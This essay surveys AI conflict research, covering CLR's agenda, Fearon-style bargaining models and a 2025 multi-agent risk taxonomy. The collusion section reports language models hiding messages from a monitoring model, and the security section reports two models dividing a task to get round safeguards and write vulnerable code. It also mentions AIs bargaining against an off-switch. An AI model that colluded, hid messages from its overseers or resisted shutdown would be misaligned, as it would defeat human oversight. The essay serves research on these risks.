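# Reasons for AI conflict research that do not depend on suffering-focused ethics

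## What AI conflict research is and which values it was built on

AI conflict research is the study of why AI systems might enter harmful conflict with one another and how their designers could prevent it. Conflict here means that agents with different goals fail to cooperate and incur losses they could all have avoided. Examples include a war, or a blackmailer carrying out a threat because the victim would not pay. The agents may be autonomous AI systems, or people and governments who act through AI tools. The field draws on game theory, machine learning and the study of war in international relations, and much of it concerns systems more powerful than today's.

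AI conflict research overlaps with cooperative AI, which is research on helping AI systems, and the people using them, reach outcomes that benefit all parties. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes cooperation problems at every scale, from driving on a highway to preparing for a pandemic. AI conflict research concentrates on the cases where a failure to cooperate is destructive. Both fields take the parties' goals as given, which separates them from the better-known problem of alignment. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its overseers want, but two intent-aligned systems can still fight each other, as generals loyal to different countries can.

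Suppose two shipping companies share a harbour, and each leaves its dealings with the other to an AI system. Each system demands the better berth and threatens to withdraw its half of the tugboats, which large ships need to dock, if the other refuses. Each company has told its system never to give in to threats and always to carry out its own, because nobody gives in to a known bluffer. Neither system yields, so both withdraw their tugs and the harbour closes, which is worse for each company than taking the worse berth would have been.

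Game theorists call this kind of situation Chicken. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives it payoffs of 0 each if both sides yield, 1 for the firm side and −1 for the other if only one yields, and −10 each if neither does. Compared with yielding, firmness gains one point against an opponent who yields and loses nine against one who doesn't, so it does better on average as long as the chance of meeting a firm opponent is below one in ten. If both companies put that chance at one in twenty, both will build firm systems, making the disaster certain. The threatener loses as well as the target because, as Clifton notes, doing harm has direct costs and may bring retaliation or legal action.

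### Suffering, extinction and executed threats

The damage in the harbour is financial. More powerful agents could damage almost anything the target cares about, and how bad that would be depends on one's moral theory.

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes several reasons people hold such views. Some believe that helping a person matters more the worse off that person is. Others think it is more important to make existing people happy than to create new happy people, so nobody is wronged by never being born. Others believe that no amount of pleasure elsewhere can make up for torture. Still others hold an old idea, with Epicurean and Buddhist versions, that happiness is the absence of suffering,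 in which case extra pleasure has no value of its own.

These views make a large practical difference if the future contains a vast number of minds. Sotala and Gloor cite estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those minds lived in hellish conditions, their suffering would exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on that scale.

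A future with 10^20 happy lives and 10^18 miserable ones will seem extremely good to someone who counts a happy life as +1 and a miserable life as −1. Someone who gives misery a hundred times the weight of happiness will be indifferent between this future and an empty universe, and anyone who gives misery more weight than that will prefer the empty universe.

The extinction-focused view starts from the same large numbers but leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. If the future could hold so many good lives, the main aim should be to prevent human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, such as a world under the lasting control of an AI whose values no human would share. Supporters of the two views still agree on a good deal. Sotala and Gloor argue that nearly every plausible value system gives some reason to avoid s-risks, and someone with suffering-focused views can oppose extinction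 because it would kill the people now alive. They disagree about trade-offs, since a classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering symmetrically, might accept astronomical suffering in exchange for even greater happiness.

Suffering-focused thinkers worry so much about executed threats because threats can give an AI system a motive to cause suffering. In the standard story of AI catastrophe, a system indifferent to humans kills them as a side effect of pursuing something else. The dead do not suffer, and an indifferent system has little reason to keep people alive in misery. But a system that wants a concession from an agent that cares about the welfare of others can gain leverage by threatening that welfare, and the more horrible the threat, the greater the leverage. If the target refuses and the threatener follows through, the result is suffering chosen because it was what the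 target most wanted to prevent. People who focus on extinction also consider this outcome terrible, but they must weigh it against the danger from an indifferent system, which looks more likely.

### How the Center on Long-Term Risk came to study conflict

The Effective Altruism Foundation first published Clifton's agenda as *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. In January 2020 it appeared under the name of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that aims to reduce s-risks. "Transformative" AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

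In a March 2021 overview of its work, the Center on Long-Term Risk explained the reasoning behind the agenda. It judged that several of the largest s-risks are "agential", meaning that some agent causes the suffering on purpose, and that one of the most promising ways to reduce them is to make powerful AI systems more cooperative by intervening in their design. This argument starts from a concern about suffering and treats conflict as a cause of it. The overview adds that more cooperative systems would be valuable to everyone who wants to shape the long-run future, whatever their ethics.

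The agenda is worded quite neutrally. Clifton uses "cooperation failures" to mean potentially catastrophic inefficiencies, such as destructive conflict, coercion and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. The research questions cover AI governance, the credibility of commitments, peaceful ways to bargain, experiments on existing AI systems, humans who supervise or operate AI, and the foundations of decision theory. Most of this could be useful to a reader with no special concern for suffering. But the selection of topics is not necessarily neutral. For instance, the agenda includes surrogate goals, a device for diverting threats onto something harmless, which is what someone would look for if their greatest fear were that threats would be carried out.

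According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk still aims to reduce s-risks and still mainly researches conflict between powerful AI systems. One of its two current programmes is on how language models come to adopt malicious personas. The other is on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents will interact that are certain to leave each agent at least as well off as under their default behaviour. The group says on its research page that the 2020 agenda still influences its work, especially the second programme.

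In early 2020, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was an outsider to this work, wrote in the AI safety digest Alignment Newsletter that "it makes sense to focus on this agenda" if s-risks far outweigh extinction risks. He saw few plausible routes to an s-risk, since an amoral system would have no particular use for human suffering. The most plausible route he could find was conflict in which threats are carried out.

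In his second paragraph, Shah considered ethical views on which s-risks are worse than extinction but do not completely dwarf it. On those views, he expected other technical safety research to do more good. He thought an AI that does not care about humans was a more likely failure, and one that technical work could more easily address. His argument applies even more strongly for people who think extinction is worse than s-risks. He allowed that the agenda might be quite important for strategy research, and he disclaimed expertise. Flo, who summarised the agenda for the newsletter, was more positive and thought work on cooperation useful on most value systems. Shah was ranking research options before companies had deployed language-model agents in large numbers, and he did not consider harm from systems already in use. His argument therefore weakens the extinction-focused case for conflict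 research but does not affect the case based on present harms.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reached a similar view of its own work. In the 2021 overview, CLR argued that preventing conflict may be extremely valuable even to people who do not care about reducing suffering. Conflict could destroy humanity's future directly, make another such catastrophe more likely, or waste so many resources that civilisation falls well short of what it might have been. Still, CLR concluded that the work is "more clearly important by downside-focused lights" than on mainstream longtermist views. Downside-focused people give priority to making bad outcomes less likely, and longtermists put great weight on effects in the far future. CLR's concession deserves to be taken seriously because an organisation that wants collaborators has reason to say its work suits everyone equally.

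### What could replace the original reason

Anyone who sets suffering-focused ethics aside needs another reason to do AI conflict research. Three are available, and each depends on different beliefs.

Present harms are another reason for this research, though CLR's list omits them. Software that sets prices or trades shares already interacts with other software of the same kind, and people lose money when the interaction goes wrong. Preventing deaths, fraud and large financial losses can be justified on common-sense grounds, without a special moral theory. The evidence for this reason is also the easiest to check, because the events have already happened. It is uncertain whether those events have much to do with the conflicts that worried CLR.

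AI might make a war between great powers more likely or more destructive, and such a war could end in extinction. Allan Dafoe warned in a 2017 talk that superhuman AI in strategic domains could profoundly destabilise international politics and pose existential risks. The risk of extinction gives people with an extinction-focused view a clear reason to study such wars, but for most others, a war that killed a billion people without causing extinction would be reason enough. Concern about AI catastrophe in general doesn't require an extinction-focused view either. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* treats the subject as complementary to longtermism and not dependent on it.

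Powerful AI systems might survive their conflicts but waste much of the future's potential value through arms races, sabotage or standoffs that never end. If value grows in proportion to resources, permanently losing a tenth of them is as bad as a one-in-ten chance of losing everything. Of the reasons for AI conflict research, this one requires the most assumptions: that the future is vast, that it will probably be good, and that decisions made now can affect how its most powerful inhabitants bargain.

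Which kinds of conflict matter depends on the reason for studying them. Someone worried about present harms will look at commercial systems that fail often but do modest damage each time. Someone worried about war will look at governments, with human leaders still making decisions on both sides. Someone concerned with lost value will care about wasted resources even when no one is hurt, whereas on a strictly suffering-focused view such waste is hardly a loss. The threat to torture, which is the central case for CLR, need not come up under any of these three concerns.

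### Suspicious convergence

There is a general reason for caution when a project begun for one reason turns out to be justified by several others. *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (Lewis, 2016) gives the example of Oliver, who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor replies that she cares about human welfare, Oliver concludes that the opera is the best cause for that too. Eleanor should suspect that his love of opera led him to this conclusion.

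The suspicion has a statistical basis. Every possible project can be plotted as a point on a chart, with its score for the arts on one axis and its score for welfare on the other. If the scores are unrelated, knowing which project is best for the arts doesn't help us find the best one for welfare. Usually they are somewhat correlated and the points form an ellipse, so a project that excels for the arts will probably do fairly well on welfare but seldom come top. One cause is specialisation, as when a sprinter trains in ways that don't improve throwing. The other is chance, because among the many projects that are very good for the arts, one will probably have some further quality that puts it ahead on welfare. Lewis adds that a double winner is less surprising when the correlation is very close, when a few projects are far better than the rest, or when there are few candidates. The last exception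 doesn't apply to AI safety, which has many candidate projects.

Oliver could be biased and still be right, and Lewis thinks Eleanor should usually keep talking to him. In reply to the statistical argument, *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* offers a collection of admittedly weak arguments that agreement between the best long-term and near-term priorities would be unsurprising, without claiming that they do agree.

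The essay draws a useful distinction for AI conflict research between doing some good on other grounds and being among the best things to do on those grounds. The research quite likely does some good, for the same reason that a fast runner can probably throw. The claim that it is among the best options is much bolder and needs its own evidence, which has to come from a search that starts with the other concern. A person whose main worry is great-power war should ask what prevents great-power war, and may not end up at AI bargaining. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, which describes a philanthropic programme on competition between the United States, Russia and China, puts diplomatic channels first among its priorities for 2025.

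Lewis also describes a symptom to look for. Some advocates of animal charities came to believe that the far future matters most but kept recommending the same charities. If the new belief had really guided their recommendations, it should have changed them, since the charities that do most for animals today are unlikely to be exactly those that do most for the far future. The same test applies to AI conflict research. If present harms, great-power war and lost future value really support it, each should favour some of its projects over others, and some projects should drop out. So for each case, from pricing software to military crises, the question is whether it supports the research that CLR set out to do or different research with the same name.

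## Why capable agents might still fight, and when research could prevent it

Conflict research is useful only if capable agents would not settle their disputes anyway, and there is a good argument that they would. Fighting destroys things both sides want, so two sides that can foresee roughly how a fight would end should be able to agree on a similar division and avoid the destruction. Political scientists face the same puzzle about war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gave an answer that CLR later adapted to AI.

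### The bargaining range

States A and B both claim a territory worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, A will win all of it with probability 0.6, and each side will lose 10 in the war whoever wins. A can therefore expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. A prefers a settlement to war if it gets more than 50, and B does if it gets more than 30, which leaves less than 70 for A. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. These splits are the bargaining range.

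Fearon generalizes this by setting the value of the prize at 1. If A wins with probability p and the two sides' costs are c_A and c_B, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the total cost of fighting, so the more destructive a war would be, the wider the range of possible deals. A change in the military balance shifts the range but does not eliminate it. If A's chance of winning in the earlier example rose to 0.9, the range would run from 80 to 100.

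Many scholars had explained wars by arguing that both sides expected to gain from them. Both sides in the example do expect to gain from war, but a 60–40 split would give each of them 10 more. An explanation of the war therefore has to show why they did not agree to that split.

The result assumes that the sides can divide the stakes or compensate each other with payments. It also assumes that neither leader would rather have an even chance of everything than half for certain. Fearon doubts that many leaders have had that preference, though Hitler may have. He sets aside irrational leaders, and leaders who start wars because the losses will fall on other people.

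Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the model to a war between AI systems and humanity. He is concerned with the catastrophe for humans and does not appeal to suffering-focused ethics. He limits the analysis to AI systems about as powerful as humans, because much weaker systems would pose little danger and much stronger ones would have no more reason to bargain with us than we have to bargain with ants.

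### What can still cause a fight

**Private information** can lead to war when each side knows things about itself that the other does not, such as how good its weapons are or how much loss it would tolerate. If A and B each put their own chance of winning at 0.8, each expects 70 from war, and no split of 100 gives both 70. Given these losses from fighting, a bargaining range exists only if the two estimates add up to less than 1.2. The extra 0.2 is the two sides' combined loss from fighting, as a share of the 100 at stake.

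In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces, and it knew how much its own army had improved. Sharing that knowledge might have persuaded the Russians to compromise. But Fearon doubts that the Russians would have believed it, and he considers it unthinkable that Japan would have revealed it, since Russia would have been harder to beat if it knew Japan's war plans.

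The sides can fight even if they agree on the odds of winning. Suppose both know that A has a 0.6 chance of winning, but A doesn't know what war would cost B. If the cost is 10, B will concede up to 70, and if it is 30, B will concede up to 90. A thinks the higher cost is 60% likely. A can get 70 for certain by demanding 70. If it demands 90, there is a 60% chance that B concedes and a 40% chance of a war worth 50 to A, which averages 74. A therefore does better on average by demanding 90, despite the 40% chance of war.

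B cannot solve this by announcing that war would do it little harm, because it would say so even if it were false. In July 1914 the German secretary of state told his ambassador in London to expect bluster from St Petersburg. Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, and the warning had little effect on German leaders. Mobilising troops is more convincing because it makes war more likely, and a state that was bluffing might not dare to take that risk.

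Goldstein expects this problem to be worse between humans and AI. A benchmark score does not translate into a probability of winning a war, and humans and AI systems have never fought one. Some humans may also never consider bargaining with AI systems because they are so sure the systems are mere tools.

**Commitment problems.** Sometimes both sides can see a good settlement but cannot trust each other to keep it. If the territory is a holy site that neither side will divide, they could draw lots and give A a 60% chance. The draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is better than war for both. But if B loses the draw, it has nothing, and fighting is still worth 30 to it. The draw therefore prevents war only if something makes the loser accept the result. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war.

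A concession can also change who would win the next war. Suppose the territory includes hills that would raise A's chance of victory to 0.8. Once A held them, it could reopen the deal and refuse anything below 70. B would then get between 10 and 30, when it could have expected 30 from fighting at the start. Goldstein sees the same problem in bargaining over an off-switch for an AI system, since a system that accepts the switch becomes weaker in every later dispute. Similarly, a declining power may attack a rising rival because it cannot rely on the rival's promises once the rival is stronger.

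**Incompatible commitments.** Both sides may also commit to demands too early. If A commits never to accept less than 65 and B commits never to accept less than 45, each demand lies within the bargaining range, but together they total 110, which is more than there is to divide. The companies in the harbour made this mistake, each betting that the other would yield.

The Center on Long-Term Risk described a small version of this in machine learning. Its researchers trained agents with LOLA, a learning algorithm that accounts for how the other player learns, then paired agents from separate training runs, as if different developers had built them. The agents did well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome. In Bach or Stravinsky, where two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers, they often reached an outcome that was worse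 for both than another they could have reached. These are toy games, but they show that an agent can learn to cooperate with its training partner and still fail to cooperate with a stranger.

**False detection of an attack.** Agents who keep the peace by threatening retaliation may retaliate against an attack that never happened. In 1983 Soviet early-warning equipment wrongly reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. An automatic system might have no person to make that judgment. If it had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day, it would have about a 31% chance of at least one within a year.

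**A preference for harming others.** If A disliked each unit that B held as much as it valued a unit of its own, it would refuse any share below 60. If B felt the same way about A, no split would leave both better off than war. Such extreme spite is unlikely, but milder forms also narrow the range of splits that both prefer to war, which leaves less room for error about the other side's strength or resolve. An AI system that wanted to harm others against its overseers' wishes would be misaligned, whereas the other causes can operate even between systems that serve their overseers faithfully.

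*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance. Research could still reduce the number of fights without predicting any one of them, much as road engineers reduce crashes.

### When conflict-specific research makes a difference

Whether the research is worth doing also depends on what would happen without it. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a sequence of three posts from October 2022, asked what would have to be true for it to add anything to work on alignment and capabilities. They considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities, and confined themselves to the technical design of such systems. On their analysis, two conditions must both hold:

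- AGIs will not always avoid conflict, even when it is materially costly.
- Intent alignment is either insufficient or unnecessary for preventing such conflict.

The first condition can hold because AGIs become able to start a harmful fight before they can avoid one, or because the fight isn't harmful by their own standards, as when they are extremely spiteful.

The second matters because conflict researchers would have nothing left to do if intent alignment were both sufficient and necessary to prevent these conflicts. Ordinary alignment research would prevent them where it succeeded, and no other work could help where it failed. Alignment is insufficient if systems that faithfully try to do what their operators want can still end up fighting unintentionally, and it is unnecessary if designers can make even a misaligned system less prone to conflict, for example by not rewarding it during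 training for doing better than others.

Clifton and his colleagues focused on what they called unendorsed conflict, which results from decisions that none of the humans behind the AI systems would approve after proper reflection. They excluded cases where a government orders its AI to start an unjustified war, because a better-designed AI would not change what the government wants. This exclusion matters for anyone mainly concerned about great-power war, since human leaders may want a war or at least be willing to risk one.

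### Would capable, aligned systems keep the peace by themselves?

Optimists hope that advanced AI will be far better at bargaining than states have been. Allan Dafoe coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. One reason to take it seriously is that software can prove things about itself that a government cannot. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* describes a program that cooperates if the other program's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of that program will cooperate, and neither side can gain by switching to another program.

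Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes two more ambitious devices. Two AGIs could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only the information needed for a bargain. They could also jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. In the territorial example, the inspection would establish A's chance of winning and B's costs, and the successor would enforce the result of a lottery. Intent alignment is a further safeguard, since an aligned system should check with its overseers before doing anything irreversible.

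CLR's reply is mostly about timing. AGIs may be capable of starting destructive conflicts before they can redesign themselves or examine a rival's inner workings. Even an AGI that could build a more transparent successor might put it off, because a rival could get ahead in the meantime. Clifton's other doubt would apply to mature systems too. Whether a very complex agent is willing to fight may depend on so many things that nobody can verify it without running computationally intensive simulations.

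Better proof also does little to prevent incompatible commitments, because someone has to commit before knowing what everyone else will do. Agents could reduce the problem by adding a fallback procedure to use if their demands clash.

Consulting overseers could fail as well. *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), the last post in the sequence, considers an aligned system that lacks some ability to cooperate, or misunderstands what its overseers want, at a moment when asking them does not help. The system may already have locked in a design that cannot solve information or commitment problems. It may have unintentionally changed its overseers' preferences, so that they approve of something they would once have rejected. Or a catastrophe may have left the overseers unable to correct it.

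These replies show that aligned systems could fight, not that they probably would. How likely they are to fight depends partly on whether AI systems become more cooperative as they become more capable, which experiments could test. Research could also make things worse. Clifton points out that perfect credibility might end some conflicts while a modest improvement in credibility might cause more, because agents would make threats more often if their threats were more believable. AI systems that cooperate better with one another might also collude against humans.

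### Could the work wait for better AI?

Someone who expects aligned systems to fight might still prefer to leave the problem to them. Aligned AI assistants could do research much faster than people, so perhaps humans should focus on aligning them and then ask them how to bargain. The Center on Long-Term Risk gave several replies to this argument in its 2021 overview.

Alignment may fail early, and then the trustworthy assistants would never exist. If it succeeds, the early systems will have to bargain with one another over the design of their successors, using whatever understanding of bargaining they already have, and a mistake at that point could become permanent. Competition may also lead developers to skip modest assistants and go straight to highly capable systems, leaving humans to solve the problem mostly unaided. If capable successors do arrive, they may face competition that moves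 too fast for careful thought about cooperation. CLR added that knowing the limits of cooperation would be useful now, because it would help people judge how long a world with many powerful AI systems could last and how much bargaining failures would waste.

The argument from lock-in seems the strongest, but it supports only part of the agenda. It justifies learning enough to avoid irreversible mistakes, while some other problems can wait until good assistants exist. The argument from early misalignment is also limited. As CLR acknowledged, misaligned agents may have no motive to use good bargaining methods, so inventing such methods would not help much in that case, though work on the systems' goals might.

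CLR's researchers accepted part of the objection in 2022. They concluded that people should give priority to working out how they would use aligned assistants to reduce conflict, and lower priority to questions they could probably leave to the assistants. Someone confident that aligned assistants will arrive before any dangerous bargaining begins should go further and leave nearly all of the research to them.

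### Where values enter

Neither of CLR's conditions mentions suffering. A conflict counts as costly to the agents when they would all prefer some other outcome, whatever they care about. A suffering-focused person and an extinction-focused person could agree completely on whether AI systems will fight and whether research would stop them, because these are questions of fact. They would still disagree about how valuable it is to prevent each conflict. The sequence assumed that the expected losses are large enough to matter.

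The difference is greatest when alignment has failed. Clifton and colleagues argued for preventing conflict after an unrecoverable failure because this could make outcomes worse than extinction less likely. On an extinction-focused view, nearly everything of value is already lost by then, so it matters little whether the AI systems that took over fight each other, while on a suffering-focused view it may matter more than anything else. But after some alignment failures, humans can still regain control. A fight between misaligned systems could then kill many people or destroy the chance of recovery, and almost everyone has reason to prevent that.

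Conflict between aligned systems, however, could ruin a future that was otherwise going well. People who set suffering-focused ethics aside therefore have the most to gain from research on this kind of conflict, and their case for that research depends heavily on alignment not being enough to prevent such conflict.

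## A taxonomy of multi-agent risks written for mainstream AI safety

Some researchers well outside the Center on Long-Term Risk also argue that alignment alone will not keep AI systems from fighting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defends this idea without appealing to suffering-focused ethics. Its 44 authors include researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many universities, though they may not all endorse every claim. They addressed a field that had mostly studied one AI system at a time, often serving one person. Their taxonomy includes only risks that are new, much harder to deal with or different in kind when several agents are present.

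### Three ways for a group of agents to fail

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' own goals agree. People want the members of a team to cooperate, for example, but want the sellers in a market to compete. When people want cooperation, the failure is miscoordination if the agents share a goal and conflict if their goals differ but overlap. When people want competition and the agents cooperate anyway, the failure is collusion. The taxonomy leaves out cooperation between agents with completely opposed goals, because one could gain only what the other lost.

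To demonstrate miscoordination, the authors trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. In a simulation, an ambulance came up behind both cars on a two-lane road. The American model moved right to let it pass and the Indian model moved left, and they blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs. Two copies without this training blocked it in 2. The authors warn that the simulation is much simpler than real driving.

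The taxonomy defines conflict more broadly than everyday usage does, as any outcome that some agent could improve on without making another worse off, provided the agents' goals partly overlap. Overfishing counts as well as war. In a 2024 experiment by Piatti and colleagues, language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and even the best model kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. A more trivial example would be an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later.

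Sellers keeping prices high is the standard example of collusion, but the taxonomy also covers AI systems that hide messages from their overseers. Motwani and colleagues had one language model conceal a message in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model watched for it. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time. Many proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on one system to check another, and would fail if the two colluded. Someone who cares only about extinction therefore has a reason to study collusion.

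### Seven risk factors

The taxonomy also lists seven overlapping conditions that make these failures more likely. Most can contribute to more than one kind of failure.

- Information asymmetries: private information can block a sale as well as a peace settlement. The owner of a sound used car may be unable to sell it because buyers can't rely on the owner's word.
- Network effects: small changes to agents or their connections can change how a whole network behaves. When GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote news articles in different styles, its accuracy on factual questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.
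- Selection pressures: training and competition favour some dispositions over others. Vallinder and Hughes ran a repeated game in which later generations of agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, while groups of GPT-4 agents began at around 70% and declined.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that react to one another can set off feedback loops, as automated traders did in the 2010 flash crash.
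- Commitment and trust: whatever solves a commitment problem by making promises believable can also make threats believable. Ransomware works better if the hacker can guarantee to restore the victim's files after payment.
- Emergent agency: a group may have abilities or goals that none of its members has. Separate tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals might together be able to design a dangerous compound.
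- Multi-agent security: large numbers of agents create new methods of attack and new targets. Jones and colleagues split the job of writing vulnerable code between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one with few. The pair succeeded 43% of the time, and either model alone less than 3%.

The evidence for these factors is uneven. Emergent agency is the only one without a case study, and the authors call their discussion of it quite speculative.

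### What changed from the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda

Hammond and colleagues call Clifton's 2020 agenda "highly relevant" but say that it proposed research, while they wanted to explain the risks behind it. The two works also differ in content.

| Topic | Clifton | Hammond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Credible commitments | A full section, including programs that read each other's code | A risk factor, with more on limiting commitments and keeping humans involved |
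| Private information | Part of the section on peaceful bargaining | A risk factor that also covers deception |
| Threats | A central problem, with surrogate goals as one remedy | Short entries under conflict and under commitment |
| Effects of training agents together | A set of open questions | Part of selection pressures |
| Non-causal reasoning | Part of a section on rational agency | One paragraph, on agents that resemble each other |
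| Collusion | No section | One of the three failure modes |
| Networks and unstable dynamics | No section | Two risk factors |
| Security | A brief question about attack and defence | A risk factor |

Threats have lost the most prominence. The 2025 examples are blackmail with private information, hacking that cuts off a system's resources, ransomware, and coercion with AI-controlled weapons. These would worry almost anyone, and none involves a threatener who creates suffering because that is what the target most wants to prevent. Safe Pareto improvements, the subject of one of CLR's two current programmes, receive only brief mentions.

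Clifton's agenda raised the question of non-causal dependencies in general. The 2025 paragraph takes a more practical form of it, concerning agents that actually meet, and does not discuss agents with no causal contact. Suppose two agents built on the same model face a Prisoner's Dilemma. With Clifton's payoffs, each loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. An agent that thinks its opponent will make the same choice with probability q expects to lose 3 − 2q by cooperating and 2q by defecting, so it should cooperate if q is above three quarters. Critics reply that one agent's choice does not cause the other's, and that defecting reduces an agent's loss by 1 whatever the other does. The dispute matters in practice if millions of people use assistants built on the same few models.

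The taxonomy does not include s-risks, but Clifton's agenda was also worded neutrally. Their absence is therefore weaker evidence of a change in values than the reduced attention to threats is.

The surviving topics are not an independent endorsement of CLR's agenda, because Clifton helped organise the 2025 work and co-led its section on conflict. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on safe Pareto improvements, also co-led the section on commitment. Other researchers led the sections on collusion, networks, unstable dynamics and security. A broader group with a different purpose produced a different list, as one would expect if that purpose had guided the choice of topics.

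### Earlier arguments from survival and human welfare

Two works from 2020 are better evidence that people can reach this subject from other starting points. *ARCHES* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) starts from human survival. It asks what existential risks AI might create in the next century and how technical research could reduce them. It examines 29 research directions and considers the possible harmful side effects of each. It also introduces "prepotence", roughly the power to transform the world in ways that humans cannot stop. In its announcement of the work, CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Critch worked, described prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to arrive sooner, but sufficient for a substantial existential threat. On this view, a group of AI systems could endanger humanity without outthinking it in every field.

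*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, started from human welfare. According to GovAI's summary, people often struggle to take opportunities that would make everyone better off, and AI research could help. This gives almost everyone a reason to want AI that helps people negotiate or keep agreements, but it is less relevant to whether powerful AI systems will fight each other. The paper inspired the Cooperative AI Foundation, which later published the taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues.

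In *Some AI research areas and their relevance*, Critch also scored established research fields by how much contributing to them, or learning from them, might reduce existential risk from AI. Few others in this literature have tried this. He thought present-day technical research would help mainly by preparing for what governing bodies will demand of AI over the next 10 to 30 years, since they can hardly require a technique that nobody has begun to develop.

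A low score in Critch's table can mean that a field does little for safety, or that it could both help and harm. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of rational agents, received a 3 out of 10 partly for the second reason. The ranking also depends on a disputed forecast. Critch appears to expect that ordinary incentives will lead people to do much of the work on learning human preferences and making systems robust, while governance will be far harder. Someone who expects alignment to be the harder problem would rank the same fields differently, even if they cared just as much about extinction.

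### How governments and laboratories describe the problem

Governments have largely treated multi-agent risk as a problem of managing deployed software. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes a section on infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. Its companion report on agentic risk management lists "Multi-Agent Stability" as a principle of testing and deployment, alongside traceable identity and human oversight.

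Australian guidance on multi-agent risks has moved closer to the problem of conflict. Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* introduced guidance for organisations that control all the agents involved, and warned that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily safe. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which the government commissioned from the same institute, considers agents that interact across organisational boundaries. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) gives partners, suppliers and customers as examples of the other parties.

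A company's own agents should mostly share its goals, so its main worry with them is miscoordination. Agents that represent different companies can fail in other ways. A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent seek different prices, so they can fail to reach a deal that would benefit both companies. Agents for two suppliers can collude against the buyer. A business has ordinary commercial reasons to prevent all of these failures.

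The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment of general-purpose AI, has wider official backing, with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations on its advisory panel. Its announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), highlights rapid progress in autonomous operation. This progress makes encounters between agents more likely, but it is not evidence about how those encounters will go.

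Google DeepMind had seven affiliated authors on the taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues, more than any other AI company. Two of them, Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo, led the conflict section with Clifton. Hughes had earlier helped show that simulated agents cooperate better in social dilemmas if they dislike unequal outcomes. A laboratory can want agents to cooperate simply because it wants its products to work well together. However, the authors wrote as individuals, so their work does not commit Google DeepMind to any view of how serious these risks are.

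### A list without a ranking

The taxonomy does not rank its risks by importance. Hammond and colleagues give no probabilities or estimates of total harm, and they call for new methods for assessing how likely and severe the risks are. In February 2025, they thought most of these risks had not yet emerged. Of their thirteen case studies, ten are experiments or simulations. The other three concern German petrol stations, the 2010 stock-market crash and automated military systems, and none of these involved a language model.

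The closest thing to a ranking in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* is a footnote. Miscoordination should become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other, because agents with a shared goal will use those abilities to reach it. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because the agents' goals are at odds with what people want. For example, a more capable price-setting system may be better at colluding. This gives a funder some reason to leave miscoordination to ordinary technical progress. But a risk that grows with capability can still be small, and the footnote does not compare conflict with collusion or rank the seven risk factors.

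A funder deciding between research on bargaining and research on network security would need to know how much harm each problem is likely to cause and how much of it another grant would prevent. The funder would also have to compare both with research on aligning single systems, which the taxonomy deliberately leaves out. By its own account, the taxonomy also almost entirely neglects the benefits of multi-agent systems, which a funder would need to count before paying for restrictions on those systems.

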